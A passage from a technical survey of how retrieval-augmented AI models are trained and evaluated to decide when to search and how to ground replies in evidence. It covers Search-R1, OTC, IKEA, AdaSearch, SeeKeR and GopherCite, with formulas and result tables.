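The reversals make Sparrow's decisions look better, but they are hard to interpret. A fluent reply from memory can persuade a rater that there is nothing to check, even when it is wrong. Glaese and colleagues also report reversals only for turns where Sparrow left evidence out, and raters might have changed their minds just as often on turns where they and Sparrow had agreed.

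The raters' first judgement measures whether a person expects a reply to come with a source, not whether the model needs to search to answer correctly, since the rater can't see what the model would say without searching. Glaese and colleagues give "What is the radius of Earth?" as an example of a question that calls for evidence, although a large language model can usually answer it from memory. A source still lets the user check the answer. Whether to search for such facts depends on how much the developer values that check compared with a faster, cheaper reply.

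The agreement rate also depends on the mix of messages. Factual questions are easy to tell apart from questions like "How are you?" Agreement would probably be lower on messages that fall between the two, such as a request for advice that depends on one or two facts.

### The documented rules of current assistants

Anthropic's rule is that Claude answers questions about established facts without searching, which would include a question about the radius of the Earth. Claude also answers directly when the user wants an analysis of material already in the conversation, and it searches when the user explicitly asks it to. It typically runs one to three searches for a question about a single fact, and can run ten or more to compare several things.

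According to Google's documentation, Gemini decides whether to search, and may reply without searching even if the developer has switched the search tool on. When Gemini bases a reply on search results, Google attaches a record of the queries and sources. A reply made without a search has no such record, so a developer's software can show the user whether Gemini searched.

In OpenAI's products, users and developers can overrule the model's choice about whether to search. ChatGPT may choose to search based on what the user asks, or the user can select search manually, according to both OpenAI's original announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, and its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Developers can control the choice with a setting in each request, as described in OpenAI's guide to tools.

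Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the assistant should fill gaps in its information from the context or from trusted outside sources, including the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. In an example about the population of Paraguay, the approved reply follows a web search and gives about 6.97 million. The spec rejects a reply that gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644, because the model's knowledge is likely to be out of date.

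The approved figure in this example is 14% higher than the census figure and applies to January 2025, little more than two years later. Paraguay's population can't plausibly have grown that fast, so most of the gap must come from the difference between a census count and the United Nations estimate behind the approved figure. The search did find a more recent number, but a good reply would also mention that the sources disagree, and the agent would have to read more than one source to do that.

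Another pair of examples concerns facts that a model may or may not have memorised. An MD5 hash is a 32-character string calculated from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the spec allows the assistant to give it from memory. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate it. The two questions are almost identical and would be hard for a classifier to separate from their wording alone, so the model has to judge whether it has memorised the answer.

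The spec also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking refines the simple calculation, which only separates good replies from bad ones. A search that doesn't change the answer can still be worthwhile if it turns a hedged right answer into a confident one. A search can also be worse than not searching if a bad page turns "I don't know" into a confident wrong answer.

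According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat products, which show how its instructions about searching have changed. dbreunig (2025), in *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, noticed that a newer prompt encouraged Claude to search, and guessed that this was mainly because people were increasingly using it for search tasks. PPC Land's *claude ai system prompt leak reveals search mechanisms* describes a longer, leaked prompt with a "never_search" category for timeless or stable facts.

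The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, also covers requests with missing information. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes a new section instructing Claude to use a tool that could supply that information, such as search, before asking the user. This is reasonable if searches take seconds and users dislike answering clarifying questions.

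Willison also points out that the previous prompt had named the current US president, because the model's older training data could lead it to deny that this person held the office. Anthropic removed that line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. A developer who expects many questions about a fact that has changed since training can state the current fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to search for it. This works only for changes the developer already knows about.

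Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, which Willison considers arguably more important. Unofficial copies contain further instructions. One that elvec1o posted in *Claude Opus 4.7* has a new section called "search_first", which reportedly requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present, however confident it is. If the copy is accurate, the rule addresses the main weakness of uncertainty signals, because Claude would search even when it is sure of an outdated answer. It would also cause many searches that only confirm what the model would have said.

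These documents describe intended behaviour but don't report how often the models follow it. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* describes a small test by one developer, rhyannonjoy, in which OpenAI's models answered questions about unchanging facts and trivial arithmetic without searching in all three runs. Most of the test used the older GPT-4o, and such questions are the easiest cases to get right. A harder test would use questions whose answers have changed since training but which the model still answers confidently from memory.

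## Training search by whether the final answer is correct

With an outcome reward, developers can train a searching model without demonstrations or ratings, as long as the training questions have known answers. The model reasons, searches any number of times and writes an answer, and the reward depends only on whether that answer is correct. Jin, Zeng and colleagues described this method in *Search-R1* in March 2025, and *ReSearch* presented a similar one the same month. Other researchers soon extended it to browsing websites and searching with images, according to *LOTAPO* (2026).

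### How Search-R1 answers a question

1. The model receives a question and a short instruction. It should reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. The instruction contains no examples of good searches.
2. The model writes its reasoning, followed by either a search query or an answer. Special markers show which of the two it is.
3. After a query, software retrieves three passages from a copy of Wikipedia made in 2018 and adds them to the context. The retrieval program, E5, looks for passages close in meaning to the query.
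4. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers. If it does neither in the right format, software inserts a line saying that the action was incorrect and the model tries again.
5. The attempt ends when the model answers or has used up its allowance of actions.
6. Software gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches a known answer, and 0 otherwise.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. The best 7-billion-weight model answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average. A model of the same size without this training, which was given passages for every question, scored 30.4%. Another, trained by reinforcement learning to answer from memory, scored 27.6%.

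The smaller model gained less from training with search, and it did worse on one dataset, Bamboogle, whose questions combine several facts. There, the 3-billion-parameter base model, previously trained only to continue text, scored 8.8% after training with search and 22.4% after training without it.

In Sparrow's reinforcement learning, a query's reward did not depend on the reply that followed. In Search-R1, the reward for the answer also applies to every query that led to it, so the model can learn which queries find useful pages. But a useless query in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the one that found the answer. Researchers were still working on this problem in late 2026. *EG-GRPO* (2026), for example, uses evidence to assign credit to individual steps of a search.

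### Comparing attempts at the same question

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because some questions are easy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) solves this by having the model attempt each question several times and comparing the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

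If the model makes five attempts and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.82. The algorithm raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the correct attempts, including its queries, and lowers the probability of the text it wrote in the wrong ones. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If all five attempts are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

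Search-R1 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) by default. PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward and compares each attempt with that estimate, much as Sparrow's training did. GRPO needs no second model and learned faster in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but its rewards collapsed when training went on for too long. GRPO ended about one point ahead for three of the four models they trained, but PPO ended eight points ahead for the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter base model.

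### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

Each attempt contains passages that software pasted in. If the training algorithm treated these passages as the model's own writing, a correct answer would train the model to produce passages from Wikipedia and a wrong answer would train it to avoid them, neither of which would help it search.

Jin and colleagues therefore give each token a mask I, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if software retrieved it. The loss for an attempt is

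(I₁ × loss₁ + I₂ × loss₂ + …) / (I₁ + I₂ + …).

The retrieved passages stay in the context and still influence what the model writes next, but with masking, training doesn't treat them as actions to encourage or discourage. Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%, as large a difference as the one between the two algorithms.

### Why a correct answer gives no reason to search less

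A correct answer earns the same reward after four searches as after none, so the model isn't penalized for searches that don't change its answer. A search lowers the reward only if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Training on easy questions doesn't correct the habit of searching unnecessarily. If the model always answers a question correctly, with or without searching, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor the attempts that skip the search. On harder questions, attempts that include a search succeed more often, so training makes searching more likely, and the habit can then spread to easy questions. Jin and colleagues saw the number of searches rise during training.

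*AdaSearch* tested the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on the same seven datasets. The model searched on every question and scored 39.4%, somewhat below the figure in the original paper. When it had to answer from memory, it got 27.6% right. More than a quarter of the questions therefore needed no search, and searching on every question produced a net gain of about 12 correct answers per 100.

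Unnecessary searches can also make answers worse. *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) classed test questions as easy if the untrained model had answered them correctly from memory at least once in several tries, and as hard otherwise. On the easy questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without search scored 57.2%, while the version trained in the style of Search-R1 ran 2.7 searches per question and scored 35.4%.

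### Paying less for answers that took more searches

An obvious remedy is to reduce the reward for each search. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, call their version OTC, short for optimal tool calls. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of searches, m. In the PPO version, the factor is

cos(mπ / (2m + c)),

where c is a constant that controls how quickly the reward falls (not the cost of a search). With c set to 4, the limit on searches, a correct answer earns 1.00 without a search, 0.87 after one, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four.

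The GRPO version compares m with n, the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt at the same question so far. If n is at least 1, the factor simplifies to sin(mπ / (m + n)). When n is 2, a correct answer that used two searches gets the full reward, and one that used four gets 0.87 of it. The model is therefore penalized only for searches beyond the fewest that have led to a correct answer.

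Multiplying the score for correctness by the score for using few searches means that a wrong answer gets no reward, however few searches it took. When Wang and colleagues added the scores instead, the model raised its reward by searching less without answering correctly. Suppose the model would be right 30% of the time from memory and 40% of the time after one search, and the search score is 1.00 for no searches and 0.87 for one. Adding the scores gives an average reward of 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 for answering from memory and 0.40 + 0.87 = 1.27 for searching, so the model learns not to search. Multiplying them gives averages of 0.30 and 0.35, so it learns to search.

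The table compares the two methods on Natural Questions.

| Model and algorithm | Search-R1: correct | OTC: correct | Search-R1: searches | OTC: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

OTC cut the number of searches in every case and reduced accuracy noticeably in only one. But all four averages are close to one search per question, even though the models surely know some answers better than others. The models most likely learned to stop repeating searches but still made the first one almost every time. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO version was better at avoiding searches on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it averaged 0.43 per question.

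Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on search unless penalised for it. The PPO figures support this strongly, but the GRPO figures show only a small increase.

### How a model can earn the reward by searching too little

The system that Huang and colleagues built, IKEA, adds a bonus for answering correctly with few searches and a much smaller one for having searched before a wrong answer. With the values that *AdaSearch* gives for these bonuses, 0.2 and 0.05, and a limit of three searches, the rewards would be:

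| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, no search | 1.20 |
| Correct, one search | 1.13 |
| Correct, three searches | 1.00 |
| Wrong, at least one search | 0.05 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 |
| Wrong format | −1 |

The bonus of 0.05 may look odd, since it rewards a failed attempt. Without it, a wrong answer to a hard question earns nothing whether or not the model searched, while on easy questions the attempts without a search earn the most. The model then learns not to search from the easy questions and applies this to the hard ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the bonus from their 3-billion model, searches fell from 1.07 to 0.89 per question and accuracy fell from 48.4% to about 46%. (They print 43.2%, but that average includes one score given as 0.21, which must be 21%.)

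The choice of training questions also affects how often the model searches and how accurately it answers. IKEA trains on equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Training on easy ones alone reduced searches to 0.49 per question and accuracy to 43.3%.

*AdaSearch* tested a simpler penalty that subtracts 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 33.2%, compared with 38.1% for Search-R1. The penalty led the model to stop searching on questions it could not answer from memory, and it was right only 36% of the time when it answered without searching. For example, it named Alexander McQueen instead of Christian Louboutin as the designer famous for red-soled shoes, and it placed the Lincolnshire village of Southrey in the parish of "Little Sleaford" instead of Bardney.

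IKEA's bonuses don't guarantee good decisions either. On Natural Questions, its 3-billion-parameter version averaged 1.00 searches on easy questions and 1.02 on hard ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The 7-billion version did better, averaging 0.59 and 0.89. *AdaSearch* trained a 3-billion model with IKEA's original settings, and the model skipped the search on only 8% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The paper concluded that the model needed more training, and a longer run produced much better decisions.

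Some developers instead encourage models to search more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards a model for trying again, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra searches. Such rewards can suit research questions on which a model tends to give up early. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes another approach, R1-Searcher++, which reduces the need for later searches by rewriting retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them and training the model on the result.

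### AdaSearch's two training stages

When the reward includes a penalty for searching, a single number is used to train two skills, answering questions and deciding whether to search. If the model fails without searching, the reward doesn't show whether it should have searched or recalled the answer correctly from memory. AdaSearch trains the two skills separately, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each.

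In the first stage, the model practises answering with and without search:

1. Software gives the model each training question with two different instructions. One tells it to answer by reasoning, with no search tool. The other lets it search, much as in Search-R1.
2. The model makes ten attempts without search and five with it.
3. Each attempt earns 1 if the answer exactly matches a known one, and 0 otherwise.
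4. GRPO compares the ten attempts without search only with each other, and does the same for the five with search.

Because of this separation, training never weighs a correct answer from memory against a correct answer from a search. The model gets better at both, whereas Search-R1's training lets searching displace recall.

In the second stage, the model learns to choose:

1. The model from the first stage answers each training question K times without searching.
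2. Software calculates the solve rate, p = correct answers / K. The check is more lenient here and accepts any answer that contains a known one, since the aim is to find out what the model knows.
3. If p is at least 0.5, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that the model can answer it from memory. Otherwise the label is "no".
4. The model receives a third instruction, to reason about whether its knowledge is sufficient and finish with "yes" or "no". It earns 1 if this matches the label and 0 if it does not.

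In use, the model makes this decision first, then answers without the search tool if it decided "yes" and with it if "no". For the question about red-soled shoes, the trained model recalled Louboutin, decided "yes" and answered correctly. For the question about Southrey, it noted that it didn't know the parish, decided "no" and found Bardney in the first passage.

The labels require no human work and are specific to each model, so a developer can recalculate them for a new one. Even one answer per question (K = 1) gave usable labels. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) follows a similar order with an agent that works with images, which first learns to solve tasks and then to rely less on tools. This cut the agent's tool calls by orders of magnitude while its accuracy rose.

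### Measuring the search decision

Counting searches can't show whether an agent left out the right ones. *AdaSearch* therefore compares each decision with whether the model could answer that question from memory. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Model can answer from memory | Model cannot answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Does not search | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Searches | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

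Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of skipped searches that the model could safely skip. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of unnecessary searches that it avoided. The search-decision F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

An agent that always searches has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. An agent that never searches and answers 27.6% of questions correctly has 27.6 true positives, 72.4 false positives and no false negatives per 100 questions, so its F1 is 55.2 / 127.6, or 43.3%. *AdaSearch* reports 27.6%, which is the agent's precision. The same error affects every model in the paper that never searches, and it makes the trained agents' lead over those models look larger than it is.

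The next table gives averages over the seven datasets for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights. The F1 for the model trained without search is recalculated from its accuracy on each dataset (the paper reports 23.1%). The "Bonus for the right decision" method adds 0.5 to the reward when the model searches on a question it initially could not answer, or doesn't search on one it could.

| Training | Correct answers | Search-decision F1 | Searches per question |
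|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 23.1% | 36.2% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 1.64 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1% | 51.3% | 1.00 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7% | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 1.08 |

AdaSearch made about a third fewer searches than Search-R1, and its accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower. With a Llama model of the same size, the gap was 1.7 points (39.0% against 40.7%) and the F1 was 60.6%. The extra decision step takes time, but AdaSearch still responded about 20% faster on average because it ran fewer searches. Searching less also reduced its exposure to bad pages. A harmful document placed first in the search results misled Search-R1 in 92% of cases and AdaSearch in 77%.

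F1 favours agents that skip searches, because it ignores true negatives. When the researchers increased the simple penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 per search, F1 rose from 47.3% to 48.7% while accuracy fell from 33.2% to 32.1%. Balanced accuracy is a useful check because it gives equal weight to questions that need a search and questions that don't. AdaSearch scored 76.3% on it, ahead of 74.0% for the next-best method and 50.0% for Search-R1.

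Developers can adjust how readily the agent searches by changing the solve-rate threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased searches from 1.08 to 1.21 per question and accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8%, but lowered F1 to 46.2%.

### Knowing the answer and knowing whether a search would help

AdaSearch's precision was only 45%, so more than half of the answers it gave without searching were marked wrong. Exact match is strict and probably rejected some acceptable answers, but others were plainly false. When asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, which is by Mary Elizabeth Braddon, the model answered "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" without searching. Its reasoning before deciding not to search contained the same error, so it gave no sign that a search was needed.

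The labels also leave out r, the chance that a search would repair a bad direct reply, because a solve rate estimates only p, the chance that a direct reply is good. A question gets the label "no" even if searching would fail too. For example, the model correctly predicted that it couldn't directly answer when the director of the film *Panic 5 Bravo* was born. But its search returned a different film called *Panic*, and it then looked up that film's director.

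One of the paper's tests shows this gap. The researchers gave the agents questions that nobody can answer and counted searching as the correct decision. AdaSearch scored 100%. A search might confirm that the answer is unknown, but an agent that considered r would often skip the search.

A label that also recorded whether the model succeeds with search would separate these cases, and the first stage already produces attempts with search. In *Trust Within?*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues take a related approach. They sort cases into four groups by how certain the model is and how good the retrieved material is, and reward different behaviour in each.

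### Training on the live web

Most of these experiments use a fixed copy of Wikipedia because training takes so many searches. Training a model like Search-R1 on *AdaSearch*'s 8,192 questions takes about 246,000 attempts, with five attempts per question in each of six passes through the data. At 1.64 searches per attempt and $5 per 1,000 searches, the price *AdaSearch* gives for Google, the searches alone would cost about $2,000 per run. A fixed copy also returns the same passages for the same query, which makes experiments easier to repeat.

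Researchers were still using the original set-up in late 2026. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (October 2026) uses Search-R1's instructions and the E5 retriever. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, uses the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent as the baseline for its own 4-billion-parameter agent.

Other researchers now train agents on the live web. *ModalSearcher* (2026) describes an agent that can answer directly or search for text and images online. It learns first from an expert model's searches, then through reinforcement learning on live results. During training, software stores each search's results and reuses them for other attempts at the same question. This saves money and makes the comparison between attempts fairer, because identical queries return the same pages.

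*LexiHorizon* (2026) trains an agent that can also open web pages, read PDF files and run code. Two queries that mean nearly the same thing can return very different results, a problem that a retriever based on meaning partly hides. The agent therefore has to learn to try other names, descriptions and dates while it learns to plan the search.

"Multi-turn" in such papers usually means several rounds of searching for one question, not several messages from a user. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) does work with conversations. For each new message, its agent can rewrite the query several times, looking at the search results before choosing a final version. The agent is trained to get relevant passages ranked highly, not to write the reply.

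Training can also include requests that need no tools. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools in live environments, gives a reward of 1 on such requests if the model makes no tool calls and 0 if it makes any. For other requests, it penalises only the calls beyond a set allowance. A dialogue agent could learn from the first rule not to search after a message like "Thanks, that's all".

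### From short answers to conversation

Much of this training would work for a dialogue agent. The agent can search several times before replying, and developers can mask the retrieved text and find out what the model knows by asking it the same question repeatedly. The reward is harder to reuse, because exact match requires a short answer known in advance. A user who asks for ideas for a rainy weekend in Leeds could be happy with hundreds of different replies. Raters or a reward model could judge the replies instead, but the solve rate would then measure how often people like the model's replies from memory, including fluent ones that are false.

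Searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia gives the models no practice with one of the main reasons to search, which is that facts change after training. The copy dates from 2018 and the Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the models have probably read newer text than anything they can find. Solve rates could help if developers used current questions and answers. A model that confidently names a former prime minister when asked for the current one would have a solve rate of zero on that question, so the question would be labeled as needing a search. The model would still have to learn which kinds of facts change, because the training set can't include next year's changes.

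*AdaSearch* tested no model with more than 7 billion weights. A much larger model can answer more questions from memory, so always searching would waste more searches, and the best balance between searching and relying on memory could be different.

Exact match also ignores everything in the reply except the final answer. One of *AdaSearch*'s test questions asks for the occupation of Javier Alva Orlandini, a Peruvian lawyer and politician. Answering from memory, the model described him as a Mexican politician who had held posts in the Mexican government, but its final answer, "Politician", matched. The paper therefore lists the model's decision to search for him as an example of overusing search. In a conversation, the user would also have read the false claims about Mexico.

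## Making the reply follow the evidence

Rewarding a model for its final answer leaves the rest of the reply unchecked, and finding the right page doesn't help if the reply ignores it. Developers can tie replies more closely to evidence by changing how the retrieved text enters the model, by having the model pick out the relevant sentence before it replies, or by requiring a quotation that software can check. These methods help when the page is right, but a model that follows its evidence closely will also repeat any errors on the page.

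### How retrieved text reaches the reply

The simplest method, which Sparrow used, is to put the passage in the context ahead of the reply. In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the context includes a passage placing Big Ben at the Palace of Westminster, attention can carry "Westminster" forward to the point where the model has to name a place. The probabilities of the next token depend on both this information and what the model learned in training, which is stored in the weights of the same layers.

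Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with roughly the square of the text's length. Komeili and colleagues used Fusion-in-Decoder, which avoids part of this computation. It suits models with an encoder for reading and a decoder for writing.

1. Software attaches the conversation to each of the five retrieved pages, which gives five inputs.
2. The encoder turns each input into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), without access to the other four.
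3. Software joins the five series end to end.
4. The decoder writes the reply, drawing on all five series at every token.

If the encoder reads five equally long pages separately, it makes about a fifth as many comparisons as it would reading them as one text. But then only the decoder can relate one page to another. BlenderBot 2 used this method. In *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) write that with this method the model can combine facts from different pages into a false statement, or give a generic reply that doesn't use the pages.

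To see how much of the retrieved text reached the reply, Komeili and colleagues measured word overlap. The usual formula is

F1 = 100 × 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the comparison text).

F1 measures how many words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. A 20-word reply that shares 6 words with a 30-word text scores 24. Ordinary F1 compares the model's reply with the one the human wizard wrote at that point in the conversation. Knowledge F1 compares the model's reply with the sentences the wizard had clicked on as useful. A reply that copied those sentences would have a high knowledge F1 and a low ordinary F1.

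The table shows both scores for models with 400 million weights.

| Text given to the model | Overlap with human replies (F1) | Overlap with clicked sentences (knowledge F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Conversation and pages from the model's own search | 17.9 | 6.9 |
| Conversation and the wizard's pages | 20.0 | 9.6 |
| Conversation and the clicked sentences | 25.4 | 23.1 |

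The model made heavy use of the sentences the wizard had clicked when they were in its input. It drew on far less of the relevant text when it was given the whole pages the wizard had used, so much of the difficulty is finding the right sentence on a page. The result for the model's own searches is harder to interpret, because its query often finds different pages from the wizard's, and a reply that follows those pages closely can still share little with the sentences the wizard clicked.

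### Practice at copying

Komeili and colleagues also tried to make the model rely more on its pages by adding a second training task. Part of the time the model practised writing replies as before, and the rest of the time it practised reproducing the sentences the wizard had clicked, which is easiest to do by copying them from the page. They could control how strongly the training encouraged copying by changing the mix of the two tasks.

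| Share of copying practice | Overlap with human replies (F1) | Overlap with clicked sentences (knowledge F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 16.6 | 7.4 |
| 33% | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 9.6 | 8.8 |

As the share of copying practice rose from 0 to 95%, overlap with the source rose from 6.9 to 9.6, while overlap with human replies fell by almost half, from 17.9 to 9.3. The tradeoff was worst between 75 and 95%, where overlap with the source rose by 0.1 points and overlap with human replies fell by 2.1.

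Komeili and colleagues presume that the falling score reflects weaker conversation, but they did not ask people to rate these versions. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good reply in different words scores as badly as an irrelevant one. Still, a fall this large is consistent with a model that repeats its source instead of answering the other person.

### Writing out the relevant knowledge first

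SeeKeR, the system that Shuster and colleagues built at Facebook, separates finding the right sentence from writing the reply. A single model with 2.7 billion weights performs three steps, and special tokens in its input indicate which step to perform.

1. From the conversation, the model writes a search query, and software retrieves five pages.
2. From the conversation and the pages, it writes out the most relevant phrases or sentences. This is a copying task, and the difficulty lies in choosing what to copy.
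3. From the conversation and the copied text, it writes the reply.

The wizards' conversations supplied training examples for every step. For the second step, Shuster and colleagues added question-answering datasets. One of these, MS MARCO, has answers that people wrote in their own words, so the researchers automatically selected the source sentence that overlapped most with each answer as the text to copy. They discarded examples with an overlap score below 50, which left 281,658 of 808,731 examples.

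Crowdworkers then held about 100 conversations with each of three agents and judged roughly 800 replies per agent. BlenderBot 1 doesn't search, while BlenderBot 2 searches and writes its reply directly from the pages.

| Judgement | BlenderBot 1 | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 75.5% | 65.1% | 78.5% |
| Knowledgeable | 36.2% | 27.9% | 46.5% |
| Factually incorrect | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
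| Engaging | 78.7% | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Both knowledgeable and engaging | 28.8% | 21.9% | 44.0% |

SeeKeR produced twice as many replies that were both knowledgeable and engaging as BlenderBot 2 did. It had no clear advantage in accuracy, since 3.9% of its replies contained errors compared with 4.2% of BlenderBot 2's, a difference of two or three replies in 800. SeeKeR was also pretrained on general web text as well as online discussions, unlike BlenderBot 2. When Shuster and colleagues gave BlenderBot 2 the same pretraining, it used knowledge more but became less engaging, and SeeKeR still compared favourably with it.

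SeeKeR also combined knowledge with conversation better than the model Komeili and colleagues trained with copying practice. Its overlap was 8.3 with the clicked sentences and 16.7 with human replies. That model needed 50% copying practice to reach a similar overlap with the sentences, and its overlap with human replies was then only 14.2. SeeKeR is almost seven times larger, which accounts for some of the difference. But BlenderBot 2, which is about SeeKeR's size, scored lower than SeeKeR on both measures (6.7 and 16.1).

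The copied text lets a developer see where a reply went wrong. In one conversation, SeeKeR said the film director Wong Kar-wai was born in 1956, while Wikipedia has 1958. The model had correctly used its source, the film database IMDb, but IMDb was apparently wrong. In other conversations, SeeKeR recited facts about the basketball player Tacko Fall, or kept talking about chess to someone who had lost interest.

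The extra step doesn't prevent invented or mixed-up facts either. Shuster and colleagues also built a version that continues a text instead of holding a conversation, and tested it on topics in the news in January 2022. With 1.5 billion weights, it included false information in 58% of its texts, compared with 73% for GPT-2, a model of the same size without search. In one text it credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander that appeared on the same web page as one of his. Adding "January 2022" to every search query reduced the share of texts with false information to 51%, so some of the errors came from poor search results.

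### Quotations that software can check

SeeKeR writes out the evidence before the reply, whereas GopherCite reads the retrieved pages, writes an answer and then quotes a passage to support it. GopherCite puts the answer in angle brackets, the page title in round brackets and the quotation in square brackets. When asked about the dog in *Scooby-Doo*, for example, it answers "A Great Dane dog", names the Wikipedia article and quotes a sentence that mentions a talking Great Dane.

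With c standing for the retrieved pages, the probability of the whole output is

P(answer, quotation | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quotation | answer, question, c).

The model writes the quotation after the answer, so the quotation can't influence it. The quotation shows that a page supports the answer, but it may not be why the model gave that answer, and Menick and colleagues don't try to guarantee that it is.

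Once GopherCite opens a quotation, software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the source, so the model can't invent a quotation. Without this restriction, it quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after supervised fine-tuning with only 60 updates to its weights. Even with the restriction, it can choose an irrelevant passage, so people have to judge whether the quotation supports the answer.

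Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced or already knew it was false. A test with correct answers suggests that they did check the quotations. When the researchers paired each answer with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters called only 3.5% of the answers plausible and supported. The figure was 19.1% with the article's first sentence and 83.5% with a passage chosen by a human annotator.

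Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons. Like the raters, the model was given the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. They used it for reinforcement learning and for reranking. The results below come from small test sets of 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5.

| Version | Natural Questions: plausible and supported | ELI5: plausible and supported |
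|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement-trained, best of several answers | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning, as it later did in Sparrow. The benefits of the two methods also overlap, and Menick and colleagues suspect this is because reinforcement learning makes the candidate answers more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from when reranking.

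Raters preferred GopherCite's best answers to human ones 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions (counting ties as half), and to popular Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5. The researchers kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, so these questions were easier than average to answer with a source.

### Declining the least certain questions

GopherCite's training always rewarded it for attempting an answer. Menick and colleagues later added a rule that replaces the best candidate answer with "I don't know" if its reward score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions, but the answers it does give are better.

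When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions instead of all of them, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. The results per 100 questions of each kind are roughly as follows.

| | Good answers | Poor answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
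| Natural Questions, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, abstaining avoids 13 poor answers but withholds 17 good ones. On ELI5, it avoids 19 and withholds 11. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a poor answer does than no answer. Using the reward model's score to choose which questions to decline worked better than using the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

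### Supported answers that are false

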